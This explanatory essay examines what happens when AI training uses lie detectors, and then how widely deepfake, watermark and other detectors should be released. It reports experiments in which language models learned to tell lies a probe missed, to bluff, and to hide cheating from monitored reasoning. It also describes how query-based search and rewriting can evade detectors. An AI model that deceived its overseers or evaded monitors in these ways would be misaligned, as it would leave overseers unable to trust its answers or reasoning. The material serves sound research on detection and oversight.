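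Using a probe to choose which answers experts review saves the most work when lies are rare. Suppose 2% of a million answers are lies, and the probe catches 80% of the lies while flagging 1% of the truthful answers. The experts would review about 26,000 flagged answers and find 16,000 of the 20,000 lies. If they reviewed 26,000 answers at random, they would find only about 500. This gives developers a good reason to use probes, although finding enough lies to train the probe would take many extra reviews.

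To test the idea, Cundy and Gleave had AI models write DolusChat, a collection of about 65,000 conversations. Each contains background facts, a question, one truthful answer and one answer that contradicts the facts. In one example, an assistant has a record showing that a company's app recommended unsuitable content to children because of a filtering error. The company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it happened.

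Cundy and Gleave trained a probe on 5% of the conversations, using activations from the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, another small open model. It scored 0.993. By moving the threshold, they could catch from about 35% to 99.8% of the lies, but catching more than 99% meant wrongly flagging over 10% of the truthful answers.

They then simulated the raters. A lie that the probe missed was worth 2 points, the truth 1 point, and a lie that the probe caught −1. An answer worth R points was chosen over the other with a probability proportional to e^R. An undetected lie therefore beat the truth 73% of the time, and a detected lie beat it 12% of the time:

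e² / (e² + e¹) ≈ 0.73 and e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e¹) ≈ 0.12

The researchers used these preferences to train the model with two methods, DPO and GRPO. In DPO, the model learned only from the fixed pairs of answers. In GRPO, it wrote eight answers of its own to each question. A separate reward model, trained to predict the raters' preferences, scored these answers, and the training made the high-scoring ones more likely. GRPO therefore lets the model explore, meaning it can find high-scoring answers that nobody included in the examples.

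Finally, GPT-4o judged whether the trained model's answers contradicted the facts. It agreed with human judges 91% of the time.

### How often the models lied

The probe's true positive rate and the training method both made a large difference:

| Model | Lies the probe caught during labeling | Answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama model | no probe | 22% |
| Trained with exploration | 95% | 8% |
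| Trained with exploration | 57% | 93% |
| Trained on fixed pairs | 82% | 15% |

The model trained with the 95% probe lied less than the original model. The probe may not explain the whole drop, because Cundy and Gleave first trained the model to imitate the preferred answers, which could also have made it more honest.

Models trained on fixed pairs lied in under 25% of their answers when the probe caught a realistic share of lies. They lied more often with less sensitive probes, though *Avoiding AI Deception*, FAR.AI's summary of the research, reports that they never lied more than 65% of the time. These models couldn't test different lies on the reward model, and they seem to have learned roughly how often raters preferred lies but not which lies would escape detection.

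When the probe caught less than about 75% of the lies, models that explored gave lies in more than 85% of their answers. The threshold is uncertain because the paper puts it at about 60%, 70% or 75% in different places.

Many probes with excellent published scores would fall below it. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by AI agents scored 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral steps, but only 18.9% at a threshold that flagged 1%.

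A developer can raise the true positive rate by accepting more false alarms, but punishing the false alarms can backfire. Cundy and Gleave tried a cheaper scheme without expert review, in which every flagged answer received a reward of −1, even if it was true. Models trained with probes that caught 80% to 90% of lies were mostly honest. Above 90%, lying increased again, as the probe flagged more truthful answers. These results were preliminary. Cundy and Gleave suspected that the false alarms gave the reward model extra information about how the probe worked.

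### Why models lied when lying didn't pay

The average lie was a bad bet. If the probe catches a share t of all lies, a lie earns on average

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

points. The truth earns 1, so lying pays only if t is below one third. With the 57% probe, an average lie earns 0.29 points, and with an 80% probe it loses 0.4. Yet the models that explored lied most of the time at catch rates well above one third.

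The models could favor lies that the probe was less likely to catch. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a probe catches 95% of flat denials but only 20% of vaguely worded lies, and that two thirds of the lies in the examples are flat denials. The probe then catches 70% of lies overall. A model that tells both kinds in the same proportion loses 0.1 points per lie, but one that tells only vague lies earns 1.4 points per lie. Training can therefore teach a model to tell the lies that escape detection, just as a liar can learn which lies work by rehearsing with a detector.

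Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues more generally that training can favor breaking a rule whenever doing so earns more reward on average, after penalties, than obeying it. More training can then make a model less safe, because the model gets better at evading the monitor. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, lying at first earned less reward on average than telling the truth, and it came to earn more only because the models got better at it.

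A better probe doesn't remove the incentive to lie, because an undetected lie still earns the highest reward as long as the probe can miss some. It probably helps by leaving fewer undetected lies for the reward model to learn from. Out of about 60,000 lies, a probe that catches 95% misses 3,000, while one that catches 57% misses about 26,000.

If the reward model can't distinguish the lies the detector misses from those it catches, it will score every lie at about 2 − 3t points, where t is the share of lies caught, and training will favor the truth whenever t is above one third. If it can distinguish them perfectly, it will score the missed lies at 2 points, and training will favor lying. Cundy and Gleave tested a more capable reward model that had learned from the exact point values. With that model, a probe had to catch about 75% of lies to make models honest, up from about 60%.

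This result is worrying for stronger AI. It suggests that the models were honest partly because the reward model had failed to learn which lies would be rewarded. But Cundy and Gleave doubted that this was the whole explanation. When they replaced a probe that caught 88% of lies with one that caught 70%, the better reward model's recognition of lies the probe missed rose from about 35% to 55%. Lying rose much more, from about 25% of answers to 90%.

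### How far the results generalize

The models in this experiment had one to eight billion parameters and were far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. The evidence also comes from a single dataset, in which every lie directly contradicted facts the model had just received, so it can't show whether training would teach models to mislead in subtler ways, such as by leaving something out.

The training and test conversations were also of the same kind, so the results may not hold when a probe meets unfamiliar lies.

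The method could become safer or more dangerous as models get larger. The probe's score rose with model size, from 0.981 for a model with one billion parameters to 0.995 for one with 70 billion. But larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, so they might discover how to evade even a probe that catches nearly every lie. Cundy and Gleave found no clear trend among the three sizes they trained.

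### When practice helps honesty

Training can improve honest answers as well as lies. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained models to say whether a computer program was correct. If a model said yes, it received a fixed reward b, because no test can prove that a program has no bugs. If it said no, it had to give an input, and it received a reward r if the program failed on that input.

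When a program is buggy, a model can bluff by saying yes and always earn a reward of b. If it answers honestly, it earns a reward of r only when it finds a working input, which happens with probability p, so it earns pr on average. The model should therefore stay honest through training if pr is greater than b.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule in seven settings, including logic puzzles with the same structure. No model ended up bluffing when pr was greater than b at the start. Some stayed honest even when pr was slightly smaller than b. In one set of logic puzzles, the honest answer initially earned 5% less than the bluff, and all four models began to bluff more. But practice raised their success rate from 0.77 to about 0.86, and they finished between 68% and 85% honest.

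In a comparison group, the honest answer received random rewards with the same initial average, so getting better at it did not increase the reward. All four models in that group ended up bluffing.

The average payoff was a much better guide here than in Cundy and Gleave's experiment, where the truth always earned one point and only lies could improve. Here, a bluff earned the same however the model worded it, while honest answers could improve. Developers may therefore do better to reward evidence that honest models can learn to produce than to penalize lies that a probe detects. One example of such evidence is a working input for a buggy program, which is hard to fake because a test can confirm it.

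Rewarding the honest answer too heavily also caused problems. When the initial reward for it was three times the reward for a bluff, models trained on code called about half of the correct programs buggy.

### A penalty for changing too much

During training, developers often penalize a model for drifting from its starting version. Cundy and Gleave based this penalty on how much likelier an answer had become than it was under the starting model. They multiplied the penalty by a coefficient, β, so a larger β kept the model closer to its starting point.

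In an idealized version of this training, one extra point multiplies the odds of an answer over the alternative by e^(1/β). Suppose the starting model tells one undetected lie for every 1,000 truthful answers. With β = 0.1, Cundy and Gleave's usual setting, the factor is about 22,000, so the trained model would tell about 22 undetected lies for every truthful answer. With β = 0.5, the factor is about 7.4, so it would tell about seven for every 1,000 truthful answers.

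The actual effect was smaller but still large. With a probe that caught about 68% of lies, raising β from 0 to 0.5 reduced lying from as much as 95% of answers to as little as 25%. Raising β mattered much less with a probe that caught 91% of lies.

When β was only 0.001, the model's answers all began with a bracketed note about responding with caution, then mentioned vague "initial reports". Anyone who read a few would have noticed something odd. At the usual setting, the answers were varied and fluent, so evasion would have been harder to spot.

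The penalty helps only if the starting model is honest. Cundy and Gleave also questioned whether developers of the most advanced models could use a strong penalty, because developers increasingly use weak ones to train reasoning models.

### Lies that pass can still look suspicious

The model trained with the 57% probe learned to keep almost all its answers below the probe's threshold, but many of its lies still scored much higher than truthful answers. A developer could catch many of these lies by lowering the threshold, but would get more false alarms.

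He could also average the probe's scores across many answers, as detectors of AI-written text can. A model that lies 93% of the time would probably have an unusually high average even if no single answer triggered the probe. Both methods could stop working if he then trained the model against them.

Cundy and Gleave applied the probe to the original model's activations as that model processed the trained model's answers. The trained model had therefore found wording that the probe missed. This doesn't show that the trained model had learned to disguise its own internal activity.

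Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a probe to a model's activations before the model learned to bluff on logic puzzles, then applied it unchanged to ten versions that had learned to bluff. The probe could still distinguish puzzles with valid conclusions from those with invalid ones, with scores of 0.92 to 0.99. These models still represented the truth, although Evans and colleagues had worried that training might make a model sincerely believe a falsehood.

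But the probe's old threshold no longer worked. With it, the probe gave the wrong answer 55% to 98% of the time on puzzles where the conclusion didn't follow, matching the models' bluffs. A developer who kept the old threshold could have mistaken the bluffs for sincere errors. Nobody had trained these models against the probe, so a model trained to evade it might hide the truth better.

### Penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning

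Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can monitor that reasoning for signs of cheating. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues penalized a model for reasoning that revealed a plan to cheat on its task. According to Cundy and Gleave, the model's reasoning changed so that it no longer triggered the monitor.

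Google later got a similar result by accident when a penalty for taking shortcuts affected a model's written reasoning, as Dragan and Popa (2026) describe in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Google estimated the effect by analyzing a small training run that was not part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the main findings from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

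During the run, terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent, but signs of cheating in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The share of cheating that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those signs are a fair measure of how often the model cheated, there were 126 cases of cheating at the end for every 100 at the start. Cases the model didn't mention in its written reasoning rose from about 11 to 46, while those it did mention fell only from about 89 to 80. Someone who relied on the written reasoning would have thought cheating was declining.

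In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model less open, but weaker evidence that it made the model cheat more, since cheating might have increased anyway. Dragan and Popa cite the incident as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

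Using a detector to choose what a model learns doesn't always backfire. Cundy and Gleave cite a 2024 study in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, by adding a probe for it to a system that chose the best of several answers.

### Publishing a detector and training on its verdicts

None of these models needed a published description of the detector. Cundy and Gleave's model learned from preferences that the probe had influenced, and Google's learned from a penalty in the company's own training. A developer can therefore teach a model to evade a detector even while keeping the detector completely secret. If nobody uses a detector's verdicts in training, the developer can publish it without teaching any model to evade it.

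Publishing detection research makes it easier for others to train models against lie detectors. Natarajan and colleagues warn that detailed descriptions of detection methods could help developers make deceptive models harder to catch. Cundy and Gleave released their code and their dataset, DolusChat, so anyone with enough computing power can rebuild the probe and train a model against it. Their release also helps researchers look for weaknesses in detectors. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) included a probe trained on DolusChat among the eight it tested.

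Cundy and Gleave recommend that developers who train with a lie detector keep a second detector out of the training. If a model stops triggering the first detector but still triggers the second, it has probably learned to evade the first rather than to be honest. But developers who keep changing the training until the second detector stops flagging the model are training against that detector too, even if they never use its output in the reward.

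## How much does each kind of release give away?

Anyone can download the code and data behind Cundy and Gleave's lie detector, but many detector owners release much less. Some publish only a description, and others let people submit files and see the verdicts. In *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma*, Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya (2021) distinguished five levels of exposure by how much of a detector outsiders can see or query.

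They wrote about software that looks for flaws in fake images, audio and video. They consulted ten people from newsrooms, technology companies, research and human rights work, and illustrated each level with invented characters. Their conclusions about who could exploit each level are expert opinion from around 2020, and no experiment tested them.

### Five exposure levels

The lowest level of release is private use, in which one organization runs a detector without revealing that it exists. Deceivers can't study it, however skilled they are, but they may still get past it by accident. In one scenario, Twitter secretly runs 15 detectors, and all of them miss a new program that inserts people into crowds. Twitter adds a sixteenth detector for these fakes, but it catches only two thirds of them. Private use directly helps only the owner, so a newsroom that receives a suspicious video can't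 use the detector to check it.

With controlled access, the owner keeps the detector on its own computers and lets approved outsiders submit files. A deceiver then has to break into an approved user's account. In the scenario for this level, only a government manages to do this. Its agents steal a New York Times reporter's password and use the account to test a planned propaganda campaign. Google, which runs the detector, notices the sudden rise in traffic and locks the account. Agents who checked one video a week would be harder to notice. Journalists and investigators gain the most from controlled access. The owner can also withdraw access later, which it couldn't do if it had given out copies of the detector.

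At the third level, researchers describe a detector in full but withhold its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A deceiver who wants to test fakes must build and train a copy, which takes engineers, many example videos and a lot of computing power. The copy will make slightly different mistakes, so a fake that passes it may still fail against the original. Leibowicz and colleagues still thought that testing on a copy would greatly improve a fake's chances of escaping detection. They expected making fakes to take less skill over time, and the same is probably true of copying detectors, since AI can now write much of the code. Among honest users, this level helps other researchers and large companies, but few newsrooms could train a detector themselves.

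Open queries let anyone submit a nearly unlimited number of files. The deceiver sees only the verdicts, but he can keep changing a fake until it passes. This takes some programming but no research skill. The public gains more than at the lower levels, because people can check a video without training or permission. A social network that automatically labels fake videos is also at this level, even if it never offers its detector to the public, because users can post one version after another and see which ones get a label.

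The highest level is a trained detector that anyone can download. A deceiver can run it on his own computer, where nobody will notice how often he uses it. He can also inspect its weights to find changes that would lower a fake's score, or train a generator against it. This takes skill, but only one person needs it. In the scenario for this level, a researcher publishes a generator that defeats every downloadable detector, and a student plans to add it to a free video editor to make funny clips. A teenage bully could then use the editor to evade detection without understanding how the evasion works, although neither the researcher nor the student wanted to deceive anyone.

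Honest users, too, gain more from a download than from any other kind of release. Outside researchers can look for the detector's mistakes, and a journalist can check a confidential video without sending it to a company.

### How many tries evasion takes

Leibowicz and colleagues wrote that someone with open queries could defeat a detector that is 99.9% accurate by testing an average of 1,000 variations of the same fake. The arithmetic is right if the detector catches 99.9% of fakes and each variation has an independent 0.1% chance of passing. But he could still fail after 1,000 tries. The chance that at least one of them passes is

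1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

He would reach a 50% chance after about 693 tries, and a 95% chance after almost 3,000.

The 99.9% must also be the true positive rate. If one video in 1,000 is fake, a program that labels every video as real has an overall accuracy of 99.9%.

A detector's verdicts on slightly different copies of one video are rarely independent. If it reacts to the lighting on a face, for example, a little random noise may never change the verdict. Suppose that 90% of fakes always fail, whatever noise the deceiver adds, and that each noisy copy of the other 10% has a 1% chance of passing. The average chance per copy is still 0.1%, but the chance that at least one of 1,000 copies of a single fake passes is only about 10%. The deceiver would have about a 48% chance if he instead made ten quite different fakes and tried 100 copies of each.

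Guided search can make evasion much quicker. Suppose a fake has ten features with two possible settings each, and only one of the 1,024 combinations passes, so the detector catches 99.9% of them. If the detector returns a score that improves with every correct setting, the deceiver can check his original and then change one feature at a time, keeping the changes that help. This takes 11 queries. A detector that returns only a yes or no makes the search harder, but the spammers in Lowd and Meek's experiment managed it by starting from a message that the filter barely blocked.

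Owners can respond by limiting queries. In its Gemini app, Google allows about ten image checks in any 24 hours, according to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*. The table applies that limit to a deceiver with one account:

| Situation | Queries | Chance that a version passes | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent verdicts | 1,000 | 63% | 100 days |
| 90% of fakes always fail | 1,000 | 10% | 100 days |
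| Search guided by a score | 11 | 100% | 2 days |

At 10 queries per account per day, someone with 100 accounts could make the 1,000 queries in one day. The limit is therefore more likely to stop a casual attacker than a government. It also inconveniences honest users, since a fact-checking team with 200 suspicious pictures a day would need 20 accounts.

A better limit would restrict only how often anyone can submit nearly the same picture, since an honest user usually checks a picture once, while a deceiver checks many versions of it. A deceiver would then have to change the picture enough that the owner no longer recognized it.

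Limits also do less good if one successful search helps with many fakes. Someone who finds an edit that reliably fools the detector can build it into an app. Waiting 100 days may be worthwhile if he can then sell the app to thousands of people.

### What a removal or a label reveals

A platform can reveal its detector's verdicts by acting against fakes. Leibowicz and colleagues ranked these actions by how much a deceiver can learn from them. Immediately removing, labeling or demoting a post reveals the most, because he learns which file triggered the detector and can try another version at once. Doing the same after a delay reveals somewhat less. If the platform later acts against an account or a group without identifying the post responsible, the deceiver learns little. He learns nothing if the platform only counts fakes for its internal statistics, but then the fakes stay online.

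Delaying labels slows guided search more than blind guessing. If each label takes a day to appear, a deceiver who needs 11 tests in sequence must wait 11 days. One who guesses blindly can post 1,000 versions from many accounts at once and see the next day which ones have no label.

But a delay can defeat the purpose of removing a fake. The teenage bully is satisfied if his video stays up for a few hours. Another invented character, a market manipulator, may need to fool trading software for only a fraction of a second. Delays therefore make more sense against a propagandist who plans to post for years.

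Explaining a verdict also helps deceivers. If a platform says that the shadows showed a video was fake, its maker can fix the shadows in the next one. But Leibowicz and colleagues noted that people may trust a label less without an explanation. Someone whose genuine video is labeled fake also needs to know the reason in order to challenge the label.

Leibowicz and colleagues concluded that each use of a detector makes it less likely to work, especially against people who can do original research. They don't account for what the owner can learn from use. Once the owner confirms that a reported item is fake, it can become a training example, as reported spam does for spam filters.

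### Too little sharing and too much

Leibowicz and colleagues recommended "goldilocks exposure", which means sharing detectors neither too widely nor too little. If everyone can download the best detectors, hobbyists will build tools that defeat them, and ordinary deceivers will use those tools. If the detectors' owners share too little, fewer people will work on detection, and most defenders will fall behind the people who make fakes.

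One proposal is to share the strongest detectors with only a few trusted organizations. Nonprofits could vet journalists and give them limited access to weaker versions. They could also pass potentially very harmful videos on to someone with a stronger detector. A nonprofit that vetted people carelessly would risk losing its own access.

Leibowicz and colleagues acknowledged that this plan could leave newsrooms in poorer countries with little help, because vetting and training cost money. They considered the reply that this might be better than giving everyone detectors that no longer work. They thought unrestricted access could plausibly make detectors stop working, but still wanted the field to aim for fair access.

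The reply is right only if public detectors become nearly useless. As in the example with 10,000 statements, a weakened detector that everybody uses can catch more deception than a strong one that few people have, and most of the benefit would go to newsrooms that would otherwise have no detector. Those newsrooms would also have to understand that a video could easily be fake even if the detector passes it.

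### How companies release detectors now

Google and OpenAI gave selected users access to their image detectors first and opened them to the public later. For text, companies have been more cautious:

| Detector | Who can use it | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Google's SynthID Detector (images, video, audio) | Selected testers from 2025, anyone who signs in since October 2026 | Daily limits, no bulk checks by software |
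| OpenAI's image and audio detector | The public, since May 2026 for images and July 2026 for audio | Strict rate limits for software access |
| OpenAI's text watermark detector | Approved researchers and expert organizations, since October 2026 | OpenAI decides case by case |
| OpenAI's classifiers for GPT-2 text | Anyone can download them | None |

The first three look for watermarks. Leibowicz and colleagues had recommended watermarks because they are much easier to find than accidental flaws. They expected the marks to work against people who use consumer apps, but not against a government with its own software.

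In *SynthID Detector*, Google invited journalists, media professionals and researchers to join a waitlist for the tool. Simons (2026) notes in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that, for more than a year, only selected testers could use it. In *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, Kohli (2026) presented the public version as an easy way to check whether content came from Google's AI or its partners' tools.

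Anyone with an account can now use Google's SynthID Detector, so a small newsroom in a poor country gets the same tool as a large one in London. But it finds only watermarks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*. A propagandist can avoid these watermarks by using a generator from another company.

Someone who wants to remove a mark gets only limited help from the tool. For images, it reports whether it found a watermark but gives no score that could guide further edits. For video and audio, it also shows which segments carry the mark, so a deceiver can see where to keep editing. According to Rijo, Google keeps a signature of each upload for 24 hours, which could in principle help it recognize repeated checks of similar files. Otherwise, a careful deceiver may be hard to spot among the million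 or so SynthID checks people make each day across Google's products.

Google DeepMind's own researchers tested a version of the image watermark that the company offers to partners. Rijo reports that their detector still found 99.72% of the marks under worst-case alterations, with a false positive rate of 0.1%. If each new alteration had an independent chance of removing the mark, a deceiver would need about 360 tries on average. An actual search could take far more or far fewer, for the reasons given earlier.

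Deceivers can also exploit the detector without removing a watermark, because a positive result may mean only that AI edited part of a picture. A politician embarrassed by a genuine photograph could have an AI tool change the background, then spread the watermarked copy and invite everyone to check it. The detector would find the watermark, and many people would wrongly conclude that the scene never happened.

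In 2024, OpenAI invited research labs and research-oriented journalism nonprofits to apply for access to its image detector, a classifier that estimated whether a picture came from OpenAI's models. The public tool that replaced this preview looks for watermarks and signed information attached to the file. OpenAI explains in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) that it opened the tool to make the origin of content easier for people to check.

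Developers can also connect their own software to the detector. OpenAI's instructions, *Content provenance*, say that strict rate limits help protect the service against misuse, and tell users not to use repeated queries to evade watermarks. Organizations that need more checks can apply for higher limits, so a fact-checking team could avoid needing 20 accounts if OpenAI approves its application.

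Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that OpenAI kept its text detector off the public web because of "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives". That is a concern about mistaken verdicts more than evasion. At a target false positive rate of 1%, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of psychology passages of roughly 150 words, and in about 95% of passages twice as long. It did substantially worse on mathematics, where a writer has less choice of words.

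Changing a quarter of the words cut detection to 17%, as the title of Rijo's article indicates. A student who reads this learns roughly how much of an essay to reword, even though he can't use the detector. Accuracy figures are usually safe to publish, but deceivers can use figures for particular kinds of editing to learn which edits work. People who rely on the detector also need these figures, because without them they would trust a negative result too much.

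### Removing a watermark without a detector to test it

Developers released tools to remove Anthropic's text watermark within days of its announcement, even though they couldn't test them against Anthropic's detector. Anthropic announced the watermark in August 2026 and had still not published its detection tools on August 11, according to Southern (2026) in *Anthropic To Mark Claude Text & Files Under EU AI Act Code*. By August 19, one removal tool had more than 14,000 stars (bookmarks from users) on the code-sharing site GitHub, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI watermark already has removal tools*.

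Many of these tools probably didn't work. According to SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026), they often strip hidden characters or information attached to a file. But the watermark is in the choice of words, and Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermarking works* explains that the text contains no hidden characters. Removing the mark would take substantial rewriting, which one developer admitted his tool couldn't yet do.

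While Anthropic withheld its detector, people could still try to evade it, but they couldn't tell which evasion tools worked. Withholding it also kept honest readers from checking suspicious texts. A deceiver who rewrites a text thoroughly may well succeed, even if he never finds out for certain.

OpenAI's classifiers for GPT-2 text are at the other extreme. OpenAI released them in 2019 to support research on detection, acknowledging at the time that people could use them to get better at evasion. Nicks and colleagues later did so in a research demonstration, which doesn't show how many deceivers have done the same.

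Companies may soon have less freedom to choose how much access to give people to their text detectors. In a study of ways to mark AI-written text, the European Commission (2026) assessed both how easily people can verify a mark and how hard it is to learn and forge. These goals can conflict because each check also gives a deceiver information. Goedecke (2026), in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, expects European rules eventually to make AI companies offer free checks to everyone in the EU. Teachers and editors could then check text for the mark, but buyers of removal tools could also find out which tools work.

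## When does it pay to announce how deception is detected?

Releasing a detector lets more people check what they read, but it also helps some deceivers learn to evade it. A short formula compares the two effects.

### A break-even rule

Suppose a secret detector covers a share c₀ of all statements and catches a share t of the lies among them. After its owner releases it, people use it on a larger share, c₁. A share a of deceivers adapts, and the detector catches only a share t′ of their lies. It then catches more lies in total than before if

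c₁[(1 − a)t + at′] > c₀t

Suppose a detector catches 80% of ordinary lies but only 20% of lies by people who have adapted to it. If publishing the detector raises the share of lies it is used to check from 40% to 50%, it will catch more lies overall only if fewer than about 27% of deceivers adapt. If that share rises from 10% to 50%, it will catch more even if every deceiver adapts.

False accusations grow with coverage too. The table applies the rule to 10,000 statements, of which 200 are lies, using a false positive rate of 5%:

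| Detector | Coverage | Deceivers who adapt | Lies caught | Honest statements flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | 40% | none | 64 | 196 |
| Public | 50% | 20% | 68 | 245 |
| Public | 50% | 50% | 50 | 245 |
| Secret | 10% | none | 16 | 49 |
| Public | 50% | all | 20 | 245 |

If every deceiver adapts, raising coverage from 10% to 50% catches four more lies but flags 196 more honest statements, or 49 for each extra lie caught. The same release would flag about three for each extra lie caught if nobody adapted. A release can therefore pass the break-even test and still do more harm than good.

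The people who already had the detector also lose. They read a tenth of the statements, including 20 lies, and now catch four of those lies instead of 16. Everyone else catches 16 lies that they would have missed. An owner who cares only about catching lies in the statements he reads has a reason to keep the detector secret, even when releasing it would catch more lies overall.

The rule assumes that nobody can evade the detector while it is secret, which is often false. Suppose a third of deceivers have already learned to evade it by watching which lies get through. The secret detector then catches only 60% of the lies it checks. Announcing the method to raise coverage from 40% to 50% now increases the number of lies caught as long as the total share of deceivers who evade the detector stays below 53%, about twice the earlier limit.

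### When an announcement creates information

The break-even rule also assumes that honest people never respond to a detector. If they do, announcing a test can make it work better.

Suppose honest people and liars both normally give an interviewer five checkable details, so the interviewer can't tell them apart by counting details. The interviewer then announces that anyone who gives at least eight will pass. Passing is worth 1 to everybody. An honest person loses 0.2 for each detail beyond five, because remembering it takes effort, and a liar loses 0.5, because he has to invent it and might get caught.

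An honest person can add five details before the effort cancels out the benefit, so he can reach ten. A liar can add only two, so he can reach seven. At a threshold of eight, passing takes 0.6 units of effort for honest people and 1.5 for liars, so liars give up. A threshold of ten would also keep liars out, but passing would take honest people so much effort that they would gain nothing.

If a further detail takes honest people 0.5 units of effort and liars 0.2, the same announcement does harm. Liars can now give ten details and honest people only seven, so liars pass and honest people fail. A test that rewards a smooth, dramatic story might have this effect if liars can get one from a chatbot while honest people have to describe what actually happened.

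Stakes matter as much as costs. If passing is worth 3 to a liar and 1 to an honest person, the liar can justify adding six more details at the original costs, which brings him to 11, so no threshold lets honest people through and keeps him out. In general, a threshold can work only if the value of passing divided by the cost of a detail is higher for honest people than for liars. In a police interview, liars and innocent suspects may have similar stakes, because both fear prison. The stakes differ more when a swindler hopes to steal a million dollars and an honest borrower hopes for a slightly cheaper loan.

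Economists have known a version of this condition since Michael Spence's work on signaling in 1973. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) explains that a public rule can sort people perfectly if those who deserve better treatment can also produce stronger evidence more easily. Honest interviewees behaved roughly this way in the 2014 experiment, where a warning led them, but not liars, to add checkable details.

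### Raising the bar

Honest people may find it no easier than deceivers to game a test but still start out ahead. In that case, the designer can publish the test and compensate for gaming by making it harder to pass.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) introduces the problem with a school that has learned that children from homes with many books do better. Suppose the school wants to admit children whose parents own at least 100 books, and parents are willing to buy up to 50 more to get a child admitted. If the school announces a threshold of 100, everyone with at least 50 books gets in. If it announces 150, only families that started with at least 100 can reach it, so the school admits exactly the children it wanted. But parents with 100 books then have to buy 50 more that they won't read.

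Hardt and colleagues describe this as a game between a Jury, which publishes a rule, and a Contestant, who sees the rule and then decides whether to change how he looks. Rejection is worth −1 to him and acceptance 1, so he will make a change that gets him accepted if it costs less than 2. When the cost of a change is the difference between the costs of the two appearances, as with books, a program can learn from examples how far to move the threshold, and its accuracy can come arbitrarily close to that of the best possible published rule.

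For some other kinds of cost, finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, which means no efficient method exists unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this hardness result to rules that are only locally optimal, meaning roughly that no small change would improve them.

In Hardt and colleagues' model, raising the threshold cannot create information the way the threshold of eight details did. Two people who look alike to the detector at the start find it equally hard to change how they look, so they always get the same verdict. Publication can at best preserve the detector's existing ability to tell liars from honest people. It creates information only if liars and honest people who look alike at the start differ in how hard they find it to look more honest.

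The team tested its method on 7,076 short reviews from the Brazilian website Apontador, half of them spam. It assumed that a spammer loses little by adding words and about ten times as much by removing a web address, because the spam doesn't work without the address. The adjusted rule was more accurate than a standard classifier even when spammers did only a little gaming and the team's assumptions about these losses were partly wrong. But the team simulated the spammers' responses instead of showing either rule to real spammers.

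Hardt and colleagues wanted rules that could still work once published because secrecy "is not a robust solution". Details leak, and outsiders can learn a rule by watching the decisions it produces. The researchers also accepted that secrecy might be necessary in some cases.

### Raising the bar in secret

Protecting a test by both making it harder and hiding it can backfire on its owner, as Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) found in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*.

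Suppose the school sets its threshold at 150 books but doesn't announce it. A family with 100 books guesses that 130 will be enough, buys 30 and gets rejected. It would have bought 50 and passed if it had known the threshold. A family with 90 books can reach at most 140, so it fails whatever it guesses. Keeping the threshold secret therefore shuts out a child the school wanted without keeping out anyone else.

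Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as a rule's error rate when it is hidden minus its error rate when it is public. They prove that this price is positive whenever hiding the rule changes the verdict for more than twice as many people as the published rule gets wrong. For example, suppose the published rule is wrong about 10% of people, and hiding it changes the verdict for 25%. At most 10 of those 25 percentage points can be corrected mistakes, so at least 15 are new mistakes, and the error rate rises by at least five points.

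They also ran simulations with 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a website where people lend to one another. Simulated applicants saw how the lender's rule had judged other applicants, guessed the rule from these examples and changed features such as their use of credit. When applicants saw few examples, the rule was about nine percentage points less accurate than if it had been public. After 4,096 examples, the gap was still about four points. With few examples, the hidden rule rejected roughly half of the good applicants whom the public version would have approved. Applicants with few connections on the site had the least to learn from and were more likely to guess wrong.

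These results don't show that hiding a rule is always a mistake. The lender had raised its bar because it assumed applicants knew the rule, and then kept the rule from them. If the school had left its secret threshold at 100 and nobody had guessed it, the school would have admitted the right children and no one would have bought books without reading them. Ghalme and colleagues acknowledge that a hidden rule that ignores gaming can sometimes be more accurate than the best public one, and that the price of opacity can be negative. The experiment also counted applicants as good if Prosper had rated them highly, whether or not they repaid their loans.

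The main lesson for lie detection may be that honest people also have to hear about a published rule. An interviewer can explain the rule to each person before starting, but a bank that publishes its method in a technical journal may reach fraudsters and hardly any of its customers. If the bank then makes its test stricter to allow for gaming, it will mostly reject honest customers who did no gaming.

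### Giving less weight to what people can fake

Moving a threshold works well when everyone can game it about equally. But if some parents would buy ten books and others 200, no threshold can recover the original order. Frankel and Kartik studied this harder case, in which people differ in how easily they can improve their evidence.

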